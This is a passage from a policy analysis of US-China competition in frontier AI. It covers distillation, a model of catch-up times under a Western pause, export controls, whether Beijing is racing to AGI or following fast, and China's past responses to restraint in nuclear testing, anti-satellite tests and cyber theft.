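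*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, makes the strongest claim for the importance of distillation. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a few months since early 2025. The institute argues that independent developers would sometimes fall far behind and sometimes leap ahead, whereas a company that copies each new American model would always lag by the time it takes to copy one. Without distillation, the American lead might be far longer than seven months.

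But a steady lag has other possible explanations. Chinese researchers might read American publications and need a few months to reproduce the ideas, or both sides might be improving at the same rate. *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from CEPA, another Washington think tank, grants that Chinese labs may have used distillation but argues that the success of two labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot, shows how talented their researchers are.

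Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, company filings and government documents that show Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. The documents establish that distillation is widespread, but not how much of China's progress depends on it. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. China's commerce ministry responded to such accusations in July by saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Even if that is true, it has little bearing on how much distillation has helped China, because the side with the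 weaker models has more to gain from it.

Better evidence has begun to emerge since American companies made distillation harder. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly to these safeguards. But Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. So a leading Chinese developer seems to need American outputs for its most ambitious model, but also produces useful ideas of its own. That fits the "one factor among several" view better than the claim that Chinese labs mostly copy.

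### How quickly China could catch up

Suppose the West has a lead of *L* months and stops completely, while China carries on at a fraction *s* of its normal speed. At normal speed, China covers in one month what the American companies covered in one month. It therefore draws level after

*L* / *s* months.

A shorter pause of *P* months leaves a lead of *L* − *sP*. The results below are for a six-month lead and a six-week pause (about 1.4 months).

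| China's speed | Time to catch up if the West stays stopped | Lead left after a six-week pause |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1 | 6 months | 4.6 months |
| *s* = 0.5 | 12 months | 5.3 months |

Closing a nine-month lead would take 9 months at *s* = 1 or 18 months at *s* = 0.5. Moonshot's forecast is one reason to consider *s* = 0.5, since a company that releases models half as often, with the same improvement each time, moves at half speed. But each release might bring a larger improvement, in which case *s* would be higher.

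If the West slowed to a fraction *r* of its normal speed instead of stopping, the gap would close in *L* / (*s* − *r*) months. With the West at half speed and China at full speed, China would need twelve months to close a six-month gap. If both moved at half speed, the gap would never close.

China's speed may also depend on the West's. Chinese developers move quickly partly because they can train their models on the outputs of Western ones and see which approaches worked before spending scarce chips on them. If the West slowed down, China would have less to learn from Western models as it caught up. To go further, its developers would have to run the kind of failed experiments that American companies run now, with far fewer chips.

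This effect takes time to appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of China's speed comes from its own research and 60% from learning from Western models, and that the benefit of learning shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. If the West paused, China would then take about nine months to close a six-month gap, instead of six. But in a six-week pause it would still gain 1.3 months, almost as much as at full speed, because Western models would still be well ahead. China's dependence on the West is therefore a good reason to expect it to stall near the frontier, but not to expect it to stand still during a short pause.

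The effect of Western restraint would depend on whether companies stopped training new models or only stopped releasing them. If American companies halted training but kept selling access to their latest models, Chinese developers could keep distilling those models, which would help China catch up. Withholding new models while continuing to train would cost American companies sales, but it would stop Chinese developers from distilling those models while the real American lead grew.

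The formula leaves out two factors with opposite effects. Construction of American data centres could continue during a halt to training, so the companies might restart with more chips than before and quickly regain some of their lost lead. But a month of lead may soon matter more than it used to. Rhodium Group identifies recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors, as the central issue in the debate about controls. If AI systems become able to do this without people, the first country to get there might keep widening its lead over the others. Giving up even 1.4 months just before that point could then be a serious loss, though it would hardly matter if the effects arrived gradually.

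### What scarcity implies for reciprocity

China's shortage of computing power weakens the argument that the West shouldn't pause because China won't. Even if China ignored it, a six-week pause would shorten a six-month lead by at most 1.4 months. Ordinary safety rules would shorten it far less. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety rules activists are asking for would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. The West could therefore test whether China would reciprocate without losing much of its lead, as long as the test was short, though none of this is evidence that China would. An open-ended halt would be much riskier, because it would give China time to catch up on models and build up its own chip industry.

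It is less clear whether scarcity would make Beijing want a joint slowdown. A country that is behind has a reason to want one, since stopping a race is better than losing it. Bessent's remark that China talks about AI because the United States is ahead fits this view. But a freeze would also make the lagging country's inferior position permanent, which is a reason to refuse. Both arguments are sound, and which applies to China depends largely on whether Beijing expects the gap to grow or shrink.

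Rhodium Group estimated how the gap in computing power might develop. In its looser scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. In its stricter scenario, Washington enforces the controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Scenario | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
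|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Beijing expects strict enforcement and slow growth in domestic chipmaking, it should want a freeze soon, before the gap widens. If it is confident in Huawei, or thinks Washington will lose interest in enforcement, it should wait. Beijing's refusal to import H20s suggests confidence in its own industry. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably end up somewhere between strict and lax enforcement, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation. That would also give Beijing reason to wait.

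Washington can make the same forecasts as Beijing. If both governments expect the gap to widen, Beijing wants a freeze now and Washington prefers to wait. If both expect it to narrow, their preferences reverse. Two governments that cared only about their relative position and agreed about the future would therefore never want a freeze at the same time. They could both want one if their forecasts differed and each expected to lose ground. They could also both want one if they feared the technology enough to accept a worse position in exchange for safety, but a chip shortage can't create that fear.

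China's response could also depend on the design of the limit. A freeze on each side's current holdings would preserve the American lead, whereas an equal ceiling on the capability of new models, set at today's American level, would let China catch up and then hold both sides there. Beijing would presumably prefer the ceiling, and Washington would like it less for the same reason. If China rejected one kind of limit, that would therefore be weak evidence of how it would respond to the other.

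The controls may also make Beijing doubt the motives of anyone who asks it for restraint. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as closing a route around existing restrictions, but published it only days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for slower frontier development, has also urged policymakers to tighten controls and disrupt distillation so that democracies can gain "a commanding lead". These measures would also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, since the Chinese labs are its competitors.

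Rhodium Group explains how these positions connect. If fully self-improving AI is dangerous enough to require speed limits and powerful enough to decide the race, the United States can slow down without losing the race only if something slows China too. Export controls could do that without China's consent, so their American supporters believe the controls make restraint possible even if China never reciprocates. To Beijing, it looks like the United States is asking for a slower race while holding its opponent back. Chinese officials who call that containment, as the commerce ministry did in its reply to Amodei, are describing a real part of the policy, even if they also have their own reasons for using the word.

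In the assurance game, this lowers *p*, Beijing's confidence in Western restraint. The controls also encourage restraint by making it less rewarding for China to race alone. But China has much less reason to change course if the controls stay in place whatever it does than if its own restraint would lift them. CEPA's analysis raises a longer-term concern that shutting authoritarian states out will persuade them to build frontier AI without American technology, which would leave Washington with less to withhold.

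Washington could offer to relax some of the controls in return for specific Chinese limits on frontier models, with some way of tracking where the chips went. Beijing's answer would give some evidence of its motives, because a government that objected mainly to containment would have a reason to negotiate, while one intent on racing would want the chips but resist the limits.

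## Whether Beijing is racing to AGI or following fast

Beijing's response to a US offer of chips in exchange for limits on training runs would depend on why it wants the chips. If it is racing to AGI, it would want them for those same training runs. If it is a fast follower, content to copy what others have built, it would mostly want them to run AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Specialists disagree about which description fits China, and they often draw opposite conclusions from the same documents and programmes.

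### The case for a fast follower

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution most directly states the view that Beijing is following fast rather than racing to AGI. Chan (2026) told the House select committee on China in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. He granted that some Chinese companies talk about AGI, but argued that policymakers and most of the industry care more about making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them, and building AI into robots, cars and other machines.

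The main evidence for this is AI Plus, a national programme. It follows the pattern of Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign to spread online services through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines that aim for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The guidelines mention neither AGI nor superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out. In mid-2025, Singer and Sheehan described AI Plus as a rallying cry that helped officials across China find money and staff for AI projects. Liaoning Province, for instance, decided to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Doctors were using DeepSeek's models to help plan treatments, and officials were using them to search for missing people.

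AGI is rare in other official texts too. *Does China care about AGI?*, a February essay (Chan, 2026), reports one passing mention in the 2017 national AI plan and none in Xi's remarks to the Politburo's 2025 session on AI. When officials use the Chinese term (通用人工智能), they may only mean "general-purpose AI". After the Politburo used it in 2023, a *People's Daily* article explained it as the opposite of AI built for one specific task. But the article also equated it with "strong AI" that generalises as people do, which is close to the American meaning, so translation doesn't account for every mention. Chinese planners' targets are more telling than the term, since they include dates for adoption but, as far as Chan could find, none for a leap in capabilities.

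He offers three reasons why Beijing might care less about AGI than Washington does. People in China are less sure that today's methods will lead to AGI soon, and they don't assume that the first country to reach it will keep its lead. Policymakers also treat AI like electricity or the internet, whose benefits come from using them well over decades. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a conference at Tsinghua University that once someone has proved a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. A government that believed this would see little value in racing alone, because the other country could soon catch up. In the earlier tables, that belief moves a country from the prisoner's dilemma towards the assurance game.

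In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained more from spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy than from inventing them first, which supports concentrating on use. He has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than its research output would suggest, so Beijing may be aiming for diffusion even though it is not especially good at it.

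Other supporters of the follower reading point to who benefits from talk of a race. The Transformer article draws on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". It recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. American companies' motives can't show that China isn't racing. The article's better evidence is that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project on the American model would need.

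State spending fits fairly well with the view that China is following fast rather than racing to AGI. Chan told the committee that robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, and he compared China's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. Neither is called an AGI programme, though anyone building AGI would want the chips. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

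### The case for a racer

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, have argued for years that Beijing wants AGI. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) described a state-backed plan to gain a "first-mover advantage" by modelling human cognition. Xi used the same phrase at the Politburo session in 2025. CSET then checked the claim against peer-reviewed Chinese research. Its *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* reported that scientists were trying to reproduce reasoning, creativity, common sense and motivation, and that China was moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy".

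This group also explains why a Chinese race to AGI might look different from the American one. American companies mostly expect large language models to lead to AGI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* draws on leading Chinese scientists' statements and research, and on government announcements, to document a more varied approach in China. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) identify one route in particular, AI that learns by acting in the physical world through robots, drones and vehicles. If they are right, an analyst who looks only for giant training runs could miss much of the Chinese effort.

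The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing has combined frontier research and everyday applications in a single state-directed project, which makes AI Plus part of the race. The foundation also cites the 2017 plan as proof that the Party's idea of the frontier always included AGI. The passage it quotes, which Chan calls a mention in passing, calls for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of general AI. This shows that Beijing was interested in the subject early, but not how high a priority it was.

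Some local governments also promote AGI. The city of Beijing issued measures to promote general AI in 2023 and has a state-run AGI institute, and Chongqing and Hefei have similar centres. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes AGI initiatives in Wuhan that expose AI systems to real-world problems. The city's computing centres were projected to have a capacity of 30 exaflops in 2025. If that figure uses the common 16-bit measure, it equals about 30,000 H100s, or between 1% and 2% of China's total by Epoch AI's estimate. This is a serious investment for a city but far too small for a national race to AGI. Chan adds that local plans use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably and offer the same support for data, computing and applications under either name.

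People in Washington often assume that Beijing is racing to AGI. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. That recommendation concerned American policy and doesn't establish that China has such a programme.

The best recent evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI is a sentence in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, which calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan treats AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the term can no longer be translated as "general-purpose AI". The plan also lists multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm intelligence, much as Chinese scientists had when describing the path to AGI. One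 of them, Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo at Xi's 2025 session, holds that AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them.

Even so, "explore" is mild compared with the "extraordinary measures" the same plan calls for on chips, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will soon change everything.

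Robots are the hardest evidence to assign to either side. Chan counts them as adoption, but Hannas and his colleagues count them as a path to AGI. Qian suggests both are partly right. The state probably wants robots because a low birth rate will leave it short of workers, while scientists at state-backed labs interpret AI Plus creatively to justify research aimed at AGI.

This dispute matters for any agreement because a cap on the computing power used to train language models would leave the robot route open. If Chinese scientists are right about that route, Beijing could accept the cap and still pursue AGI, so its acceptance would show less restraint than Americans might think.

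### What the companies want

The heads of China's AI companies speak much more openly about AGI than its officials do. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in 2025 that the industry now regards AGI as a certainty, and that AI would then advance to a superintelligence able to improve itself repeatedly. The founder of Moonshot says he chose the company's name because reaching AGI was his moonshot, and the heads of Z.ai and MiniMax have also named AGI as their goal.

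These statements are too frequent and detailed to dismiss as slogans, though some of this is salesmanship. Qian notes that the chief executive of Z.ai gave one such interview just before the company went public. Wu also expects the final steps to depend on AI gathering experience in the physical world, which suggests a slower process than American companies describe. Chan argues that the statements also weaken the theory of a secret state project, because a government hiding one would probably have told its companies to stop talking about AGI.

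Counting words in official documents can also miss relevant technical work by companies and labs. In February 2026 MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A system at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Americans would call this a step towards recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term. Qian thinks neither was hiding anything, because automating research is useful whatever one believes about AGI. A country could therefore get quite close to the frontier of self-improving AI without its leaders deciding to race.

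### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek has openly stated that its goal is AGI and has drawn a lot of attention from the state, so each reading should fit its history. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." In July 2026 he told investors that the company put AGI ahead of maximising profit and would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit, likely to keep top models* (2026). He also called computing power the company's biggest constraint.

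Xi met DeepSeek's founder, Liang, in 2025, and the authorities then began to screen the company's investors and restrict its staff. State money followed in 2026, when the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund joined DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised $7 billion (China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026)). Liang led that round himself, which preserved his control of the company (Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026)). A second round had raised nearly $16 billion by late November, some of it from the country's most powerful state-backed institutions (The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*). The investors included the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's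 DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

| Fact | Follower reading | Racer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Liang puts AGI before profit | A founder's ambition, which the state tolerates | The state backs a company because it shares the ambition |
| Officials screen investors and restrict staff | Protection for a valuable national company | Protection for a future AGI project |
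| State funds and telecoms companies invest | Ordinary industrial policy | The start of a state-backed race |
| DeepSeek gives away its model weights | A way to spread Chinese AI | A way to win developers until China takes the lead |
| DeepSeek is short of chips | Beijing has not made AGI its first priority | Export controls leave Beijing little to give |

Most of these facts fit either reading about equally well. Governments protect and fund many companies they consider important, and Liang wanted AGI long before the state took much notice of him.

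The shortage of chips is more informative. A government determined to reach AGI first could have ordered Alibaba, Tencent and the telecoms companies to hand over computing power to its most promising lab. Instead, in July 2026, Liang was still hoping to buy chips "at a reasonable price" and planning to build large computing clusters at some point in the future. Export controls explain why China as a whole has too few chips, but not why DeepSeek should have to compete with other Chinese companies for them. (Liang was speaking to investors, so he had a reason to emphasise a problem that money could solve.)

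The new funding changes this somewhat. The two rounds total nearly $23 billion, so DeepSeek, China's best-known AGI lab, is no longer poor after years of refusing outside capital. But the total is less than 4% of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026, and DeepSeek may spread it over several years. Its funding doesn't yet look like a national effort to reach AGI first.

### Did 2026 change Beijing's aims?

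Much of the evidence for the view that Beijing is following fast dates from 2025 or the first months of 2026, and Beijing has since seen what newer models can do. In February, Chan named three signs that would suggest Beijing had begun to race: importing as many advanced chips as possible, taking over companies' data centres to pool computing power, and closing its open models to protect an advantage.

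There is little evidence of the first two. When Chan wrote, Beijing was limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, and Liang's complaint five months later suggests imports had not solved the shortage. The government wants to connect the country's computing centres in a national network, but Chan describes this as a long-term effort to use scattered resources better.

The third sign has begun to appear. In June and July 2026 the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who can fund AI start-ups. In April the state planner ordered Meta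 to give up Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that Meta had bought for $2 billion. In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed keeping the most sensitive frontier models off the public internet or inside China.

Yet the heads of Chinese labs said at the Shanghai conference in July that they felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. In a speech there, Xi praised open source but also asked for AI to remain controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees this as a familiar formula, since Xi has insisted on both development and security since 2014. In Webster's view, Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two for open models. The export controls that followed in the autumn did not end open releases. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reported that DeepSeek repeated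 its commitment to open weights in a December policy that also set stricter conditions for its strongest models.

So one of Chan's three signs has partly appeared, but a government can restrict exports without racing to AGI. The American government had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June for fear of misuse. Two of the Straits Times' sources said the Chinese authorities feared that Washington might use Mythos, one of those models, to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. That fear could by itself explain why China would guard its own models more closely.

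Fear of Mythos could still lead Beijing to race rather than follow, at least in AI hacking. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos. Beijing may be content to copy chatbots six months late but unwilling to wait that long to match a tool that can break into its banks. The same fear could also make it want a mutual ban on such tools. Its position on AI hacking may therefore be weak evidence of its attitude to AGI.

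Officials in Beijing could also come to accept more broadly the American argument that the first country to reach AGI would dominate. In 2025 The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* judged that they knew the argument but had probably not thought through its implications. They have since had more than a year to do so. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Qian quotes, worries that if China becomes convinced late, it will have to spend more to catch up and may become dangerous.

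On the evidence up to December 2026, the Chinese state still looks more like a fast follower than a racer to AGI, while several of China's leading companies look like racers. The state moved a little towards the companies' position during the year by mentioning AGI in the five-year plan and investing in DeepSeek, but neither step committed it to reaching AGI first.

### Would a follower reciprocate?

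Beijing would have less to lose from a slowdown if it is following fast than if it is racing to AGI, because a racer would have to give up its main goal. If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, it can get most of the benefit from models that already exist, and a limit on new ones would interfere little with AI Plus.

But a follower may see no need for a slowdown either. The beliefs that make Beijing relaxed about the race could also make it less worried about the danger. An official who expects AI to develop like electricity has no obvious reason to stop companies from building a stronger model, or to let foreign inspectors monitor them. A government that expects AGI soon has more reason to race but also more reason to fear an accident, so it might take a joint halt more seriously. If the sceptics are right that China isn't chasing AGI, it might therefore be hard to interest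 Beijing in a treaty about it.

A Western pause would not at first show whether China is racing or following, because in either case its labs would keep copying and improving until they reached the level at which the West had stopped. With a six-month gap, that would take roughly six to twelve months. A six-week pause would be tolerable for the West but would end long before Chinese labs had to choose between stopping at that level and going past it. To learn more from a short pause, Western governments would have to ask for something that China could do immediately, such as announcing its own limit or submitting its next large model for testing.

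Once China reached the frontier, a shortage of chips might stall its labs there, whatever Beijing intended. Such a stall would be almost as useful to the West as restraint, but it would last only until China had more chips or better ideas. Yao's example of electric cars shows that Chinese companies can begin as followers and end up ahead.

The companies' own aims matter most at that point. Liang and Wu have said they want to reach AGI, and Wu wants to go beyond it. Reciprocity would require Beijing to order them to stop, perhaps just as they were about to overtake their American rivals. A government that doesn't care much about AGI would lose little by giving that order, but it would still need a reason to give it, such as fear of an accident or a concession from Washington.

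## How China answered earlier restraint in nuclear testing, space, cyber theft and gene editing

Beijing has previously ordered Chinese institutions to halt promising work, sometimes after other countries had already stopped. Four episodes are close enough to the choice over frontier AI to compare. The United States gave up nuclear test explosions in 1992 and destructive anti-satellite tests in 2022, both times without a promise from China. In 2015, the United States threatened sanctions to get China to stop stealing trade secrets. China tightened its law on human gene editing after a scandal, without being offered anything in return.

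### Nuclear testing

The most recent American nuclear test was in September 1992, according to *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban* (Medalia, 2006), a chronology written for the US Congress. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Bill Clinton kept extending. Russia and France had already announced moratoriums, and Britain, which tested in Nevada, had to stop too.

China tested again in October 1993, a year into the American moratorium, and six more times by the end of July 1996. France also resumed testing for a few months in 1995 and 1996. Clinton responded to China's October 1993 test by ordering preparations for a possible American one, but the United States kept its moratorium throughout.

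But China had set itself a deadline in October 1993, when it publicly called for a treaty banning all tests by 1996, according to its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996). At first it insisted on being allowed to test until the treaty took effect, and on an exemption for "peaceful" explosions. The Independent reported at the time that China gave up both demands in June 1996 and said it would carry out one more test to make sure its weapons were safe.

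That test, on 29 July, was China's 45th and had a yield of only 1 to 5 kilotons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) announced both the test and a moratorium starting the next day. The United States regretted the test but welcomed the moratorium, which meant all five declared nuclear powers had now promised to stop testing (White House, *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1996)).

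China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, the second country to do so after the United States, as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out. Neither country has ratified it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and China's legislature has never approved it. China may be unwilling to bind itself more tightly than the United States does, which would be the kind of conditional behaviour that reciprocity requires. It may also find the American refusal convenient, because that refusal draws attention away from China's own.

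China carried out seven more tests while it delayed its moratorium. Analysts generally think it used them to develop smaller warheads for mobile missiles, which are harder to destroy. When it announced the moratorium, the government said that more than thirty years of work had given China a streamlined and effective nuclear force, according to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*. China therefore stopped once it had enough for its own purposes, far short of the more than 1,000 tests the United States had carried out by then.

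Outside pressure probably influenced the timing. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a paper from a Stanford University research centre, explains the moratorium partly as a way to convince other countries that China would sign on schedule, and partly as a response to a general trend towards cooperation and nuclear reductions. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 opinion article in The Japan Times, mentions Japan's moves to suspend some of its aid as another suggested motive. The article gives more weight to a technical breakthrough that would let China do without tests for a while, and expresses doubt that China would give them up for good.

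No one has publicly confirmed a Chinese nuclear test since 1996, but the United States says there has been at least one. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China used "decoupling" to hide its activities, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Decoupling means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that Washington also believes China is preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

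China's foreign ministry called US accusations of secret nuclear tests unfounded and said Washington was looking for an excuse to resume its own tests (News Central, *China Rejects US Allegations of Secret Nuclear Tests*). An international monitor had seen no evidence for the American claim (Guyana Inquirer, *No evidence to support US claim China conducted nuclear blast test*). No other government had confirmed it by mid-February, though it fitted earlier speculation by independent experts, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM. Rodgers and Bermudez note in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that American officials had raised similar concerns before, but that DiNanno gave significantly more detail.

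Even if the accusation is true, China has kept most of its promise. A yield of hundreds of tons is smaller than that of the small test that ended its programme, and far below the 20 to 80 kilotons of the test before that. But China would have cheated where detection is hardest, and anyone designing an AI agreement would have to expect it to do the same again.

China stopped testing when a treaty was almost ready and its own programme was far enough along, not because of the American moratorium alone. The moratorium probably helped to make that treaty possible, since few governments would have negotiated seriously with the United States while it was still testing. The United States also gave up little by stopping, because its lead was so large that seven Chinese tests hardly reduced it.

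### Anti-satellite weapons

China's most notorious test in space came long before the American pledge. On 11 January 2007 it destroyed one of its own ageing weather satellites with a missile at an altitude of 865 kilometres. The collision created 3,536 pieces of trackable debris, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). That is about half of the 6,904 catalogued pieces that American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests have produced (Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026)).

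Many governments protested when China destroyed a satellite in a 2007 missile test. China kept testing related missiles but is not known to have destroyed another satellite since. So when the United States promised in April 2022 to stop destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, China had already avoided the most harmful kind of test for fifteen years.

Washington then asked the UN General Assembly to encourage other countries to make the same pledge. The Assembly agreed on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, and China voted against (UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022)). By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge. Sooi's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) found that none of the other three countries that had destroyed satellites was among them. The study drew on official statements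 and interviews, including one with a Chinese expert.

Chinese diplomats objected that the pledge had no legal force. They preferred the treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia had drafted. They also called the pledge too narrow, because it restricted testing but left countries free to develop, build, deploy and use the same weapons. Yet China had also joined Russia and five other states in calling the idea "a step in the right direction", though an insufficient one.

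China's third objection was that a ban on anti-satellite missile tests would favor the United States, which had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, most recently in 2008, and so could give up testing without giving up the weapon. China's disarmament ambassador warned in May 2022 against seeking an advantage under the guise of arms control, Wang reported. The Chinese military's newspaper went further and said the American plan "conceals evil intention", according to Liu in *China's military blasts US call to ban anti-satellite missile tests*. It argued that Washington had other ways to take down enemy satellites.

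This objection is partly right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests bring little military benefit, so the United States gave up little. But China had also shown that it could destroy a satellite, so it would have given up similarly little by joining. Restraint would mainly have disadvantaged countries that had never tested.

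Sooi's Chinese interviewee gave a franker reason, which was that destroying a satellite could signal China's determination if its security were under severe threat. The option therefore has value as a deterrent even if China never uses it. The interviewee stressed that voting against the resolution didn't mean China planned another test, and added that it was "very hard for China to support a United States initiative", and vice versa. The committee votes a month earlier fit this last explanation. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2022), China opposed the American resolution and backed two Russian ones on weapons in space, while the United States did the opposite.

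China's vote suggested that it rejected restraint, but in practice it had been doing what the resolution asked. Beijing might similarly denounce an American proposal to slow frontier AI and still avoid the most dangerous kinds of development. Washington couldn't rely on this, though, because China deliberately kept the option to change its mind.

The narrow pledge also did not limit other competition in space. The weapon China tested in 2007 is now an operational system, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). Chinese satellites are also making increasingly sophisticated close approaches in high orbit, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026).

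### Commercial cyber theft

In the early 2010s, American officials accused Chinese military hackers of stealing trade secrets and passing them to Chinese companies. They distinguished this from spying on governments, which the United States does too. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with such thefts. In April 2015, President Barack Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that knowingly profited from stolen secrets. That August, weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit, the American press reported that the administration was preparing sanctions under the order.

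Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. The United States held back the sanctions. It said it had never stolen secrets for its companies, so in practice only China had to change.

The best-known measurements come from FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or in China's interest. It counted about 60 active network break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

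FireEye also found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain all of it. Xi was then reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, and both gave him a reason to restrain military hackers, some of whom probably also stole for private clients. American pressure could have contributed too, since the charges against the five officers date from the spring of 2014. The agreement may mostly have confirmed a change that Xi already wanted and that the threat of sanctions made more urgent.

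Some of the apparent restraint may have been better concealment. FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, and Chinese hackers were becoming more selective and harder to spot. In the following years, much of the hacking moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were generally more skilled.

Any restraint China showed after the 2015 cyber theft agreement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later, US prosecutors charged two men with stealing from technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and the Justice Department said this broke the agreement. China denied it. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose by annoying Washington and a stronger motive to get American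 technology by other means.

The agreement thus reduced theft for two or three years at best. That would be a poor result for a permanent ban, but two years might be most of what supporters of a temporary AI slowdown are asking for.

### Human germline editing

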